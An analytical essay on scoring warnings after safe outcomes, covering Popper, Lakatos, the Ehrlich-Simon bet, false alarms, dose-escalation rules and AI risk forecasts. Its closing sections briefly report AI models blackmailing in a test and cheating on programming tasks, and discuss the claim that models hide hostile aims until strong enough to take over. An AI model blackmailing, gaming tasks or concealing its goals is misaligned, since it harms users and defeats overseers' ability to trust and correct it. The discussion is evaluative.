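Popper wanted theorists to say in advance which observations would make them give up a theory. He accepted later repairs only if they left the theory at least as easy to refute as before. By this standard the doctor's extended range is a bad repair. After 4,000 mg proved safe, harm was 95% likely by 4,945 mg under the original range. Under the extended range the figure is 44,068 mg, so the patient would have to take nearly nine times as much without harm before the result counted as strongly against the doctor's prediction. The claim that the patient clears the drug quickly also implies a higher threshold, but a laboratory could refute it without another dose.

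The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought scientists were right to keep a good theory through some failures. When the planet Uranus strayed from the path implied by Newton's laws, astronomers kept the laws and proposed an unseen planet. In 1846 observers found Neptune close to the predicted place. Astronomers later tried to explain Mercury's orbit the same way, by proposing a planet called Vulcan, but nobody ever found it. The two proposals looked equally reasonable at the time, and both predicted something observers could look for.

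Lakatos called a series of revisions progressive if each one predicted something new and at least some of those predictions came true, and degenerating if the revisions only explained facts already known. He imagined an astronomer who explains a planet's straying from its predicted path by an unseen neighbour, then explains the failure to find the neighbour by a cloud of dust, and the failure to find the dust by a magnetic field that disturbed the instruments. Each excuse can be tested, but after several have failed it is hard to take the next one seriously.

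This helps with threats as well as doses. Suppose five weapons deliveries have passed safely. An analyst who then says that Russian anger is building up has made a new prediction, and becomes somewhat more credible if Russia's reactions grow sharper. If the analyst only says that the red line must lie beyond the sixth delivery, we have nothing new to check until someone makes that delivery.

The philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that Lakatos set no deadline, so no one could use his standard to decide when to abandon a theory. Lakatos accepted that a person could rationally keep a degenerating theory as long as they didn't deny its poor record. That rule seems right for people who give warnings too. The doctor may keep warning after 4,000 mg, but should admit to having lost by more than 20 to 1, and listeners may decide to stop listening.

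### Paul Ehrlich and Julian Simon

The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened his 1968 book *The Population Bomb* by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was over. He wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now", and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world death rate. Later editions widened the period to the 1970s and 1980s. Famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and elsewhere killed millions of people over the two decades, far fewer than he had predicted, and the world death rate fell.

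This warning failed about as clearly as a warning can, because Ehrlich gave a date and a scale and was nearly certain. If we take him to have been 95% sure, the outcome counts against his forecast by about 20 to 1. The widened period looks like a shift, since a forecast that confident about the 1970s left very little probability for the 1980s.

Ehrlich had explicitly ruled out prevention when he wrote that no crash programme would help. His defenders therefore can't rely on the new crop varieties and irrigation that greatly increased harvests, even though prevention is often a good explanation for a safe outcome. In 2009 he and his wife Anne wrote that perhaps the book's most serious flaw was being too optimistic about the future. This is the "off on timing" defence again, and it doesn't make the forecast for the 1970s correct. By 1980 listeners were justified in heavily discounting any new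 famine forecast that gave a date and rested on the same reasoning.

That year Ehrlich made a better test possible by betting against the economist Julian Simon, who expected human ingenuity to overcome shortages. Ehrlich and two colleagues bet $1,000 that a basket of five metals they had chosen (chrome, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten) would cost more in 1990 than in 1980, after adjusting for inflation. Pooley and Tupy (2020), in *Luck or insight?*, report that its real price fell by 36%, and Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque.

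Many people took the result as proof that resources were not running out. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, checked how the same bet would have turned out in other years. Ehrlich would have won in 61.6% of the 99 ten-year periods between 1900 and 2008, with an average return of 12.8%. The decade he bet on was among the 15 worst for him.

Those 99 periods overlap heavily, so they amount to only about ten separate decades. Kiel and colleagues also cite an earlier study by McClintick and Emmett, which found that Simon would have won the bet by large margins in five of the twentieth century's ten decades, and would also have won a bet on the whole century. The longer record therefore shows that a single decade was a poor test, though it doesn't vindicate Ehrlich.

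How strongly the fall in prices counts against Ehrlich's theory depends on how confident the theory should have made him that prices would rise. If it implied a 90% chance of a rise, it implied a 10% chance of the fall that occurred. The historical frequencies implied about a 38% chance of a fall, so the result favours them over the theory by only 3.8 to 1. If the theory implied no more than a 62% chance of a rise, the result is no evidence against it relative to the historical frequencies.

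The bet also had little to do with famine. Kiel and colleagues point out that business cycles, cartels and speculation all affect metal prices. Lawn (2010), in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet*, adds that prices show how scarce one resource is relative to others, not how much of everything is left. The prices of five metals also couldn't show what population growth was doing to forests or the climate. So the failed famine forecasts are a much stronger reason to discount Ehrlich than the lost bet, although people usually give the bet more weight.

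### Questions to put to the warner and the sceptic

Simon always admitted that he could lose the bet, according to Econlib's *A Longer Term Simon-Ehrlich Bet*. But he turned down a counterbet from Ehrlich and a colleague in 1995, according to *Care to Wager Again?* Refusing a bet doesn't prove evasion, since the proposed terms may not test what the person believes, but a sceptic who refuses one bet should be willing to propose another.

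Both sides should answer in writing before the next step, because afterwards each will be tempted to remember a more convenient forecast.

| To the warner | To the sceptic |
|---|---|
| What harm do you expect, and how long after the step would it show? | What would you accept as harm, and would anyone notice it in time? |
| What is the chance of harm at the next step, and at the one after if the next is safe? | What chance do you give each of those steps? If it is zero, would one harmful outcome change your mind? |
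| By what level would you be 95% sure that harm had appeared? | How far above the levels already tested does your confidence extend, and why? |
| If you later move the danger higher, what new evidence would justify that? | What evidence short of a disaster would make you raise your estimate? |
| Which close calls would support you, and which would count against you? | Which near misses would you refuse to dismiss as luck? |
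| What did you say before the earlier steps, and how did those forecasts score? | Which warnings did you dismiss before, and did any of them come true? |

The sceptics' answers matter because sceptics can also explain away results that go against them. The environmental writer Donella Meadows describes a climate sceptic named Ellsaesser who lost a $100 bet to the climate scientist James Hansen when 1990 set temperature records on all three of the measures they had agreed on. Ellsaesser said that Hansen had "lucked out" and that the result didn't change his opinion. One hot year may have been luck, but the excuse would be more convincing if Ellsaesser had said beforehand how many hot years would change his mind.

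## When to warn again and when to take the next step

A doctor can have an accurate, well-tested belief about a drug and still not know whether to object to the next dose, because that also depends on what the patient would give up by refusing it. After three safe doses, the doctor who started out 80% sure of the danger is 67% sure, but whether the patient should take 1,000 mg depends on the 20% risk from that dose and how much it might help.

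### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a precaution costs C and would avert a loss of L. Someone who takes it pays C whether or not harm was coming. Someone who doesn't will lose L with probability p, an average loss of pL. The precaution therefore pays when:

p > C / L

If it averts only a fraction e of the loss, the right-hand side becomes C/(eL).

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) describes an experiment built around this rule. Students decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salt cost $1,000 and a frost on unsalted roads cost $5,000, so salting saved money on average if the chance of frost was above 20%. A computer program advised the students, and the researchers varied how readily it recommended salt. The table shows what a student who always followed the advice would have paid over 60 nights, 18 of them with frost.

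| Chance of frost at which the program advised salt | Nights with that advice | False alarms | Frosts missed | Total bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | $56,000 |
| 20% or more | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | $55,000 |
| 30% or more | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | $60,000 |
| 40% or more | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | $70,000 |

The cheapest policy produced false alarms almost two thirds of the time. The program with the fewest false alarms ran up the largest bill.

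### How many false alarms are worth raising

The AI researcher Katja Grace applies the same reasoning to the boy who cried wolf. If losing the flock is a hundred times worse than turning out for nothing, she argues, it is worth up to 99 false alarms to stop one wolf. That is the break-even point, because 99 false alarms and one real one make a hundred call-outs, which together are as bad as losing the flock. The figure assumes that the villagers always save the sheep. If they save them only half the time, the limit falls to 49.

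Grace complains that people treat a single warning that doesn't come true as shameful, so those who see a real risk keep quiet to protect their credibility. She would rather people collected and scored each warner's record.

Her figure of 99 false alarms per wolf is an average, so it doesn't tell the boy when to stop. If the chance of a wolf is 1% on each night he cries, he has a 37% chance of raising 99 false alarms in a row. After 299 in a row, he should doubt the 1% estimate, because a run that long has only a 5% chance if the estimate is right. If his new estimate is below 1%, crying wolf is no longer worthwhile.

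One of Grace's readers replied that the neighbours may not share the shepherd's ratio. They don't own the sheep, so for them a lost flock may be only ten times as bad as a wasted night. The shepherd would then want them to come for a 1% chance of a wolf, but they would want to come only if the chance was at least 10%. After enough false alarms they will stay at home, even when there is a wolf.

Suppose the boy cries wolf on 100 nights. On 90 of them the chance of a wolf is 2%, and on the other ten it is 50%. His own ratio justifies all 100 cries. But the neighbours hear the same cry every time, and on average it means a 6.8% chance of a wolf, so they never come. If he also shouted the probability, they would come on the ten worst nights and meet about five of the roughly seven wolves expected. On the other 90 nights he could still take a smaller precaution, such as sitting up with a dog.

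### Whether caution is always reasonable

Alexander's remark on Astral Codex Ten that caution is "always reasonable" is wrong if the precaution itself is risky enough. Suppose delivering weapons has a 2% chance of leading to nuclear war, and withholding them has a 1% chance of leading to an equally terrible war. Withholding them then only halves the risk. If withholding them had a 3% chance instead, it would be the more dangerous choice, although nobody would know where either threshold was.

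Even a simple precaution like taking shelter can be expensive when millions of people take it. Sutter and Simmons (2010), in *The Socioeconomic Impact of Tornadoes*, estimate that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings. They value that time at $3.02 billion, or 65.5% of the total harm they attribute to tornadoes, compared with $521 million for deaths and injuries. Their figure for time is probably too high, because they count everyone in a warned county and many people carry on as normal.

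They value a life at $7.6 million and would value the 41 minutes of an average warning at about $8.80 per person. By those figures, and ignoring injuries, sheltering for the full warning is worthwhile if it lowers a person's chance of death by more than about 1 in 860,000. But each year tornadoes killed about 59 people, and people came under a warning some 340 million times. Even if sheltering had prevented as many deaths as still occurred, it would have lowered the average person's risk by only about 1 in 6 million per warning.

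The risk varies widely around that average. Mobile homes made up 7.6% of housing but accounted for 43% of tornado deaths, so for their residents the reduction would have been roughly 1 in a million, close to the break-even point. In October 2007 the National Weather Service began warning smaller areas around each storm instead of whole counties. In tests, this shrank the warned area by 70 to 75%, which more than triples the average risk for the people still under a warning. That puts the benefit of sheltering well above the break-even point for mobile home residents. Anyone who learns that a tornado is heading for their street faces a far higher risk than any of these averages and should shelter.

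A test can be worthwhile even when the risk is too low to justify stopping. Suppose stopping gives up a gain of 1 to avoid a possible loss of 100, so it is worthwhile if the risk is above 1%. If testing gives up 0.1 and detects nine dangers in ten, it is worthwhile if the risk is above about 0.1%. Between those two figures, people should test before taking the step and cancel it only if the result is bad.

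### Whether false alarms make people stop responding

If false alarms make people ignore later warnings, each one does further harm that should be counted in C. Much of the evidence comes from tornado warnings, because about three quarters of those issued in the United States are false alarms.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared places with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings that no tornado followed). Using tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, they found that an increase of one standard deviation in the ratio went with 12 to 29% more deaths and 14 to 32% more injuries, other things being equal. In their 2010 chapter, Sutter and Simmons estimated increases of 10% in deaths and 9% in injuries. One standard deviation in that analysis was 11.7 percentage points, and they calculated the ratio from warnings in the same state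 over the previous 12 months.

These results cover almost 21,000 tornadoes, but only 347 killed anyone, and 41 caused half the deaths. A few storms could therefore strongly influence the estimates. The economists also had no data on whether people sheltered, so they inferred a loss of trust from the casualties.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, surveyed 804 people by telephone in 17 places, within a month of a tornado or a warning. Where a county's false-alarm ratio was ten points higher, the odds that a person had taken any protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower. People's own impression of how often false alarms happened made no difference to whether they acted, and almost 65% of them thought false alarms were very rare or never happened.

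False alarms seem unlikely to discourage people who haven't noticed them. The false alarm ratio also varied only from county to county, so for this question the sample size is closer to the 17 counties than to the 804 respondents, and a few counties with unusual storms or habits could have produced the pattern. The average response rate was 11%.

*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a larger survey of 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States, found that a county's actual false-alarm ratio didn't predict whether people had taken protective action. Even at the low end of the 95% range, calculated from the published odds ratios and significance levels, ten extra points on the ratio would reduce the odds of acting by only about 6%, well short of the 18% that Trainor and colleagues found. But a typical county had only about a dozen warnings in the five years covered, so its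 ratio is a noisy measure, which could hide a real effect.

Respondents estimated on average that 39% of warnings in their area were false alarms, but the true figure was about 87%. Fifty-eight percent agreed that a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to future warnings, and 38% agreed that it would make them second-guess those warnings.

Anecdotes can make the cry-wolf effect look stronger than it is. The Nautilus article *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes the mayor of Carnation, a small town in Washington State, driving to the evacuation site each time the alarm sounded and finding that nobody else came. One resident said she no longer trusted the alarm. But if nobody came the first time either, earlier false alarms can't fully explain why people stayed away.

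In the road-salting experiment, LeClerc and Joslyn set the false-alarm rate themselves. They found that very high and very low rates each led to worse decisions, but lowering the rate slightly did not significantly change compliance or decision quality. Adding the probability of frost to the forecast improved both.

LeClerc had also tried explaining the advice in an earlier version of the task, in which students followed the program for only three nights on average before abandoning it. Teaching them the cost-loss rule, or telling them that the advice would pay off in the long run, didn't make them trust it more or decide better. So the boy should shout the probability, and shouldn't expect to persuade his neighbours by explaining expected losses. But in the same series of experiments, students who saw the probability salted less often than others when the chance of frost was only just high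 enough to justify salting.

The evidence suggests that false alarms do some damage, but much less than in the fable. Even modest damage can matter when the precaution takes little effort. Suppose each false alarm lowers by one percentage point the chance that people respond to the next real wolf. If losing the flock is 100 times as bad as a wasted call-out, the weaker response adds about as much expected harm as the call-out itself. The boy should then cry only when the chance of a wolf is at least about 2%, and Grace's limit falls from 99 false alarms to about 49. For tornadoes, Simmons and Sutter found that better detection and fewer false alarms had effects of similar size, so forecasters probably couldn't save lives by trading one for the other.

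### Dose rules that drug trials write in advance

Researchers who test cancer drugs decide after each group of patients whether to raise the dose, using a rule they write down before the trial begins. Useful doses of these drugs are often toxic, so the researchers look for the highest dose that patients can tolerate. They define a dose-limiting toxicity, a side effect bad enough to rule out a higher dose. Healthy volunteers, like those in Rennes, should face much lower risks because they have no illness for the drug to treat.

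The traditional rule for raising the dose is the 3+3 design. Three patients take the lowest dose. If none has a dose-limiting toxicity, three new patients take the next dose. If one does, three more patients take the same dose, and the researchers raise it only if none of those three has a dose-limiting toxicity. If two or more patients at any dose have one, the researchers stop raising the dose. They usually recommend the next lower dose, once six patients have taken it with at most one dose-limiting toxicity among them.

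If a dose causes dose-limiting toxicity with probability p, the chance that the trial moves past it is:

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)⁵

A dose has a 91% chance of passing if it seriously harms 10% of patients, a 49% chance if it harms 30% and a 17% chance if it harms 50%. The design also ignores what earlier doses showed about the shape of the dose-response curve.

O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher proposed the continual reassessment method in 1990 to use that information. Researchers choose a target risk and a set of possible dose-response curves, each with a prior probability. After each group, they update those probabilities with Bayes' theorem and give the next group the dose whose estimated risk is closest to the target. Babb, Rogatko and Zacks added a safeguard in 1998, escalation with overdose control, which allows a dose only if the probability that its risk exceeds the target is below a fixed limit,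 often 25%.

Suppose the target risk is 20% and there are three possible curves. Real trials use a continuous range of curves, but three are enough to show the calculation.

| Curve | Prior probability | Risk at 10 mg | At 20 mg | At 30 mg | At 40 mg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 25% | 15% | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Middle | 50% | 5% | 10% | 25% | 45% |
| Mild | 25% | 1% | 3% | 8% | 20% |

Three patients take 10 mg and stay well. The probability of that result is 0.85³, or 61%, under the harsh curve, 86% under the middle curve and 97% under the mild curve. Multiplying each by its curve's prior and rescaling so that they sum to 100% gives the curves new probabilities of 19%, 52% and 29%. If the trial may not skip a dose, all three designs now move to 20 mg. The next table shows the next step under each design after three patients have taken that dose.

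| Patients with a dose-limiting toxicity at 20 mg | 3+3 | Continual reassessment | Overdose control |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Go to 30 mg | Go to 30 mg (estimated risk 21%) | Repeat 20 mg (62% chance that 30 mg exceeds the target) |
| One | Repeat 20 mg | Repeat 20 mg (estimated risk 16%) | Return to 10 mg (35% chance that 20 mg exceeds the target) |
| Two | Return to 10 mg | Repeat 20 mg (estimated risk 24%) | Return to 10 mg (70% chance that 20 mg exceeds the target) |

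Under continual reassessment, researchers would keep giving 20 mg after it had seriously harmed two of three patients, because the estimated risk at that dose, 24%, is still closer to the target than the estimate for 10 mg. In practice, they add stopping rules to prevent this. Overdose control errs toward caution and rules out 30 mg even after six patients have stayed well, mainly because the middle curve puts the risk at that dose at 25%, slightly above the target.

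The last two methods lead to different decisions from the same beliefs because they weight errors differently. When the dose can vary continuously, a limit of 25% suits someone who thinks an overdose is three times as bad as an underdose of the same size. The researchers have to decide how much worse an overdose is before they see any results. A doctor who had also made that decision in advance could say "not yet" after a safe dose without anyone suspecting an excuse.

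### Stopping below an unknown tipping point

There is only one climate, so we can't start over as a trial can with new patients. Economists therefore ask how far to raise a level when crossing its threshold could do permanent damage. In Lemoine and Traeger's model, a safe level stays safe, so stopping keeps all the gains so far and gives up only further ones.

A simple version shows where to stop. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to B, and each unit of the level brings a lasting gain of b. Crossing the threshold destroys all the gains and causes a further loss of K. From a safe level x, a small step of size d gains bd, but has a d/(B − x) chance of losing bx + K. Going further pays as long as:

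x < (B − K/b) / 2

If B is 100, b is 1 and there is no further loss, it is best to stop at 50. This is essentially the balloon task, in which players do best to stop at 64 pumps out of 128. If the further loss, K, is 40, the best stopping point falls to 30, and if K is 100 or more, it is better never to start.

A planner can work out this level before the first step, and safe outcomes along the way are no reason to change it. They show that the levels already passed are safe, but the next step is riskier and there is more to lose. The planner can also allow in advance for doubt about whether there is a threshold at all. With K at 40, even odds that no threshold exists below 100 raise the best stopping point from 30 to 80.

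The decision also depends on the shape of the prior. Under the doctor's power-law prior, the risk of each extra unit falls as the level rises. With K at 40, another small step is worth taking at any safe level above about 17, so someone who has got that far has no reason to stop. Anyone who says "we have come this far safely, so we should continue" is relying on a prior of roughly this kind and should be able to defend that prior.

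The economist Rolf Groeneveld and colleagues study a pollutant whose damage can be reversed at a cost. This makes crossing the threshold less harmful, and people who cross it also learn roughly where it is. In the simple model, if a repair costs 40 and lets people return to the last safe level with their gains intact, the best stopping point is 60 instead of 30.

Liski and Salanié add a random delay between crossing the threshold and suffering the harm, so stopping no longer guarantees safety. In the earlier example of delayed damage, a patient who seems well after 500 mg has a 34% chance of having already been fatally harmed. Taking 1,000 mg straight away would raise that chance by 20 percentage points, compared with 30 if harm were immediate, because another lethal dose makes no difference to someone already dying.

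A patient who considered only the added risk would therefore have a reason to be bolder, even though the total risk of death would be 54%. If the patient waited two more intervals and had no symptoms, the total risk would fall to 44%, although the added risk of the next dose would rise to 24%. If an antidote works only before symptoms appear, the patient may have good reason to take it after three apparently safe doses.

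### Choosing steps that teach something

*Better safe than sorry* (Schulz, Huys and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people look for safe steps that would show them what else is safe. In the experiment, 61 people chose points on a line that paid unknown amounts, with nearby points tending to pay similar amounts. A round had up to ten choices but ended as soon as a payment fell below a marked threshold. On average, half the points were unsafe. Players started each round knowing one safe point.

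The researchers compared the choices with an algorithm that estimates the payment at every point and how uncertain each estimate is. It counts a point as safe if even a pessimistic estimate is above the threshold. Among the safe points, it identifies those that might pay the most and those that might reveal more safe points nearby.

Players strongly preferred points that were safe or could be the maximum. Being safe multiplied the odds that they would choose a point by about 4.8, and being a possible maximum multiplied them by about 5.6. The chance of revealing new safe points multiplied the odds by only 1.1, an effect that was not statistically significant.

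In a second experiment, 62 people chose points on a two-dimensional grid. Again, they didn't tend to enlarge the safe area and mostly stayed close to the starting point. They also avoided low payments in rounds where these didn't end the game, perhaps because they had learned to see them as bad. Despite their caution, they survived no more choices in the dangerous rounds than somebody picking points at random would have.

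Schulz and colleagues suggest that players were afraid of losing the round or that the task was too short for exploration. In the second case, the players may have been right to stay put, because someone with ten choices has little time to profit from a new safe area. Someone who will choose doses or temperatures for decades has much more to gain from a small, informative step.

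## Warnings about AI capability, 2019 to 2026

In 2019 the AI company OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in steps, so that people could look for harm from each version before anyone could download a larger one. OpenAI had warned about spam and fake news, not catastrophe. Critics of AI warnings still cite the episode as an early false alarm, because OpenAI held the model back as too dangerous and nothing terrible happened. Many later disputes involve the same confusion about what was predicted, so we need to know what each person claimed before we can judge whether the warning was right.

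### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). OpenAI said it would publish only a much smaller version "due to our concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It listed misleading news articles, online impersonation, abusive or fake social media posts, and spam and phishing. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it might be the wrong one. The announcement warned that harm might come at this step and included a recommendation, but gave no probability.

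In May, MIT Technology Review reports, OpenAI switched from withholding the full model to releasing larger and larger versions. They had 124, 355, 774 and 1,558 million parameters, so the increases shrank from almost threefold to twofold. The French committee wanted the same pattern of shrinking steps in the Rennes drug trial. In August OpenAI said that a worrying finding by a research partner, or malicious use of the 774-million version, could stop the last release.

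When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, it reported no strong evidence of misuse. This was weak evidence of safety, since spammers don't disclose what software they use, and OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't be aware of every threat. A survey by OpenAI's partners at Cornell University was more informative. People rated the credibility of text from the three largest versions at 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10, so the last doubling in size added much less than the one before. But another group of partners showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda.

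OpenAI then wrote that misuse would become more likely as generated text became more reliable and coherent. The company had already written in February that it expected such concerns to grow, so the warning passes the shift test described earlier, although it could look like one moved to the next model after a safe outcome. Because OpenAI never gave a probability or a date, a critic can't calculate how strongly the nine quiet months count against the warning. Those months do suggest that the delay achieved little for this model, especially as others had released larger ones since August.

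### Proposals to regulate by computing power

Later proposals often used the number of operations needed to train a model as a rough measure of how dangerous it might be. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander answers critics who say that safety advocates panicked over models trained with 10^23 operations, then 10^24, then 10^25, the level he gives for California's safety bill SB 1047.

Alexander's figure for the bill is too low by a factor of ten. AGORA's archived copy of the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. The California Assembly analysis gives the same figures. The California Senate analysis of an earlier version also has 10^26, so Alexander doesn't seem to have relied on an old draft. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) notes that the threshold matched one in an executive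 order by President Biden. The bill's closest figure to his is 3 × 10^25, which applied to the computing used to adapt a model that the bill already covered.

His argument still holds after the correction, because the bill contained no prediction of harm at any level. It would have required developers to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and test whether it could cause "critical harm" before releasing it. This amounts to "this step should be tested first". The governor vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*, so what the tests would have shown is unknown.

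Even people who thought these levels might be dangerous have lost little credibility from the safe outcomes so far. Suppose someone thinks a threshold is equally likely to lie in each of the ten tenfold ranges between 10^23 and 10^33 operations. They should give a 70% chance that everything up to 10^26 will be safe. If it is, a stake of 1 bet against them at those odds grows to 1.4, and their estimate of the chance that the threshold lies in the next tenfold range rises from 10% to 14%.

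The open letter of March 2023 was also a recommendation. It asked AI developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) puts the number of signatories at over 30,000 and describes how public attention then moved on to using AI for work, school and birthday parties. Developers didn't pause, and no catastrophe followed. That would prove a signatory wrong if they had expected a catastrophe within months, but it is hardly evidence against the view that a 1% risk justified a six-month delay.

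### A search for refuted predictions

In early 2025 a member of the effective altruism community, where many people worry about AI, tried to find out whether people warning about AI had cried wolf. She looked for predictions of AI catastrophe that were specific enough to test and had proved wrong. None of the published accusations of crying wolf that she collected cited such a prediction, and most pointed to calls for regulation instead. She then asked for examples on Twitter.

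Nobody sent the writer a prediction that met her standard, but a few replies came close. The Future Society, a non-profit, had proposed in 2023 that models trained with between 10^23 and 10^26 operations should count as potential existential risks if they were seriously misaligned, meaning their goals differed badly from what people intended. It wanted developers to pause or withdraw any such model they couldn't prove "absolutely trustworthy". The writer thought the lower limit was a mistake, because Meta had already released a model above it, but she did not count a proposal for regulation as a prediction.

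She was harsher about StopAI, a protest group. One reply claimed the group had once said that every model trained with more than 10^23 operations risked a sudden takeover and extinction, and had later removed the claim from its website. She couldn't confirm this, but called it the most straightforward case of crying wolf. The word "risked" again makes the claim hard to score. If StopAI meant an independent 10% chance for each model, 29 safe models would be 20-to-1 evidence against the claim, and developers have trained far more than that.

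The search had obvious weaknesses, most of which she admitted. She herself thought that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would more likely than not arrive within ten years. Her followers mostly agreed with her, and fewer than 10,000 people saw the request. Her standard also excluded every vague warning, although vagueness is one of the critics' complaints. Still, anyone with a good example could easily have embarrassed her. In the comments on Alexander's essay, another reader asked for a link to a refuted prediction, and the critic he was arguing with admitted to not knowing where to find one. Together, her search and this exchange make it fairly unlikely that well-known warners made many dated predictions that failed, but they are much weaker evidence about whether warners were overconfident.

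Her defence of the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton goes slightly too far. In 2023 he predicted that AI would become smarter than people in five to 20 years, and she argues that nobody can accuse him of crying wolf until 2043. But a forecast can lose support before its last date. If Hinton had spread all his probability evenly from 2028 to 2043, and no such AI had arrived, a critic's stake bet against his forecast would double by the middle of 2035 and reach 20 times its original size in 2042.

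She also wrote that if AI capable of disempowering humanity doesn't appear within ten years at most, it will be fair to say that the safety community has cried wolf. This deadline is more than most warners offer, and stricter than her own forecast requires. If "more likely than not" means 60%, she gave ten years without such AI a 40% chance, so that outcome would count against her by only 2.5 to 1 compared with a forecast that ruled the AI out. But her deadline applies only to the AI's arrival. If the AI arrives in 2032 and does no damage, she has given no figure that would make this a failed warning. One of her readers did give one, putting the chance of doom at about 90% if such AI is built. If people build it and survive, that outcome will count against that reader by about 10 to 1 compared with a forecast that survival was certain.

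Some critics treat years without disaster as evidence against a warning too soon. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) evaluates two publications from that year, the scenario *AI 2027* and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He reads both as claiming that superintelligent AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade, and argues that the necessary developments had not appeared between 2023 and 2025. If the publications did mean a 95% chance, spread evenly over ten years, a critic betting against them could have multiplied a stake by at most about 1.1, because less than one year had passed. The missing developments would be stronger evidence if the people giving the warnings had said to expect them by 2025.

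Forecasts of AI capability have also been too cautious. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra expected models to reach a 24-hour "time horizon" only at the end of 2026. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In early 2026, the testing organisation METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already 14.5 hours, though the measurement was noisy. Sceptics have similar problems. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander complains that the psychologist Steven Pinker has seemed to doubt, at every generation since GPT-2, that AI would get much more intelligent. Alexander is Pinker's opponent in this dispute and says only how it "seems", so Pinker's original statements would need to be scored as carefully as the warnings.

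### Whether the catastrophe thesis excludes any observation

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that AI trained by current methods will end up with alien preferences, and that once it is powerful enough it will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Barnett and colleagues object that this theory explains results only after they are known, which is a more serious charge than a list of failed dates. They ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about earlier systems, not for proof from a superintelligence. The blogger segyges similarly complains that believers in doom seem not to have changed their opinions as AI has changed.

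Barnett and colleagues point out that millions of people use AI models every day and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers trained these models to seem friendly, so their friendliness is weak evidence of what they would do with more power. Barnett and colleagues compare this reply to suspecting that a coworker who brings home-made biscuits to the office plans to poison everyone. They argue that the biscuits are compatible with a plot, but that nobody should believe in one without specific evidence.

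The strength of the evidence from friendly models depends on how likely their friendliness was under each view. Suppose that friendliness had a 95% chance if training reliably produces decent AI. If it had an 80% chance under the catastrophe thesis, a reader who began at even odds should now give the thesis a 46% probability. If the thesis implied that weak models would usually be hostile, and friendliness had only a 30% chance, the reader should give it 24%.

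Yudkowsky and Soares have a good reason to prefer the higher figure. They divide the future into a time before AI can defeat humanity and a time after, and a weak system that attacked people would lose. Both sides should therefore expect weaker models to behave well, so good behaviour gives the sceptics little support. But by the same argument, bad behaviour gives the warners little support unless they explain why weak systems would reveal bad motives but not good ones.

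They do cite bad behaviour by AI systems as support for their theory. Their online appendix lists six cases, including a model blackmailing somebody in a test, another cheating on programming tasks and a chatbot praising Hitler, and they write that these look just like what their theory predicts. Suppose such cases had a 60% chance of appearing under their theory and 30% under the alternative. A reader who began with 50% confidence in the theory should rise to 67% on seeing them, but should have dropped to 36% if none had appeared. A reader who would have stayed at 50% without such cases isn't justified in becoming more confident because of them.

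The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who is himself worried about AI, criticizes his own side in his 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*. He recalls a worrier who would accept empirical arguments for concern "but only a priori arguments for comfort", and replies that evidence doesn't work like that.

Barnett and colleagues risk the opposite mistake. They answer the six cases by saying that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are human vices, so the cases fit "human drives" better than alien ones. That is a fair objection to the word "alien", but a very powerful system with human vices could also be dangerous. They add that such behaviour is rare. If they count every friendly conversation as evidence of safety, they need to say how often, or how badly, models would have to misbehave to worry them.

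Some defenders of people who warned about advanced AI argue that a theory is always falsifiable only relative to a rival theory. Those who gave the warnings made testable predictions that distinguished their view from the views that such AI was impossible in our lifetimes or would only be a passive tool. They made none that distinguished it from the view of optimists who expected the same AI to turn out well, but the optimists' view is equally untestable against theirs. Critics answer that a theory can also be empty by itself, as with "The sky could be green or not green", which excludes nothing regardless of the rival theory.

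The defenders are right that likelihood ratios always compare two hypotheses, but as the critics say, a warner must still make some commitments. A reader complained that Barnett and colleagues accept only empirical evidence. Theoretical arguments can justify a starting belief, but they can't justify leaving it unchanged when relevant results come in.

Another objection is that a single figure for the chance of AI doom is very hard to check. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* compares such estimates with the work of John Graunt, who calculated from London's death records in 1662 that about 36 of every 100 children died before the age of six. Anyone could check his figure against the same records, but there are no records of civilisations that built superintelligence. People can still check what the same forecaster expects from next year's models.

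### How much a belief may rise

Carlsmith wrote his essay because he noticed that people, including himself, became more worried each time a better model came out, even when they had expected the improvement. He argues that if you know seeing the next model will frighten you, you should already be more worried.

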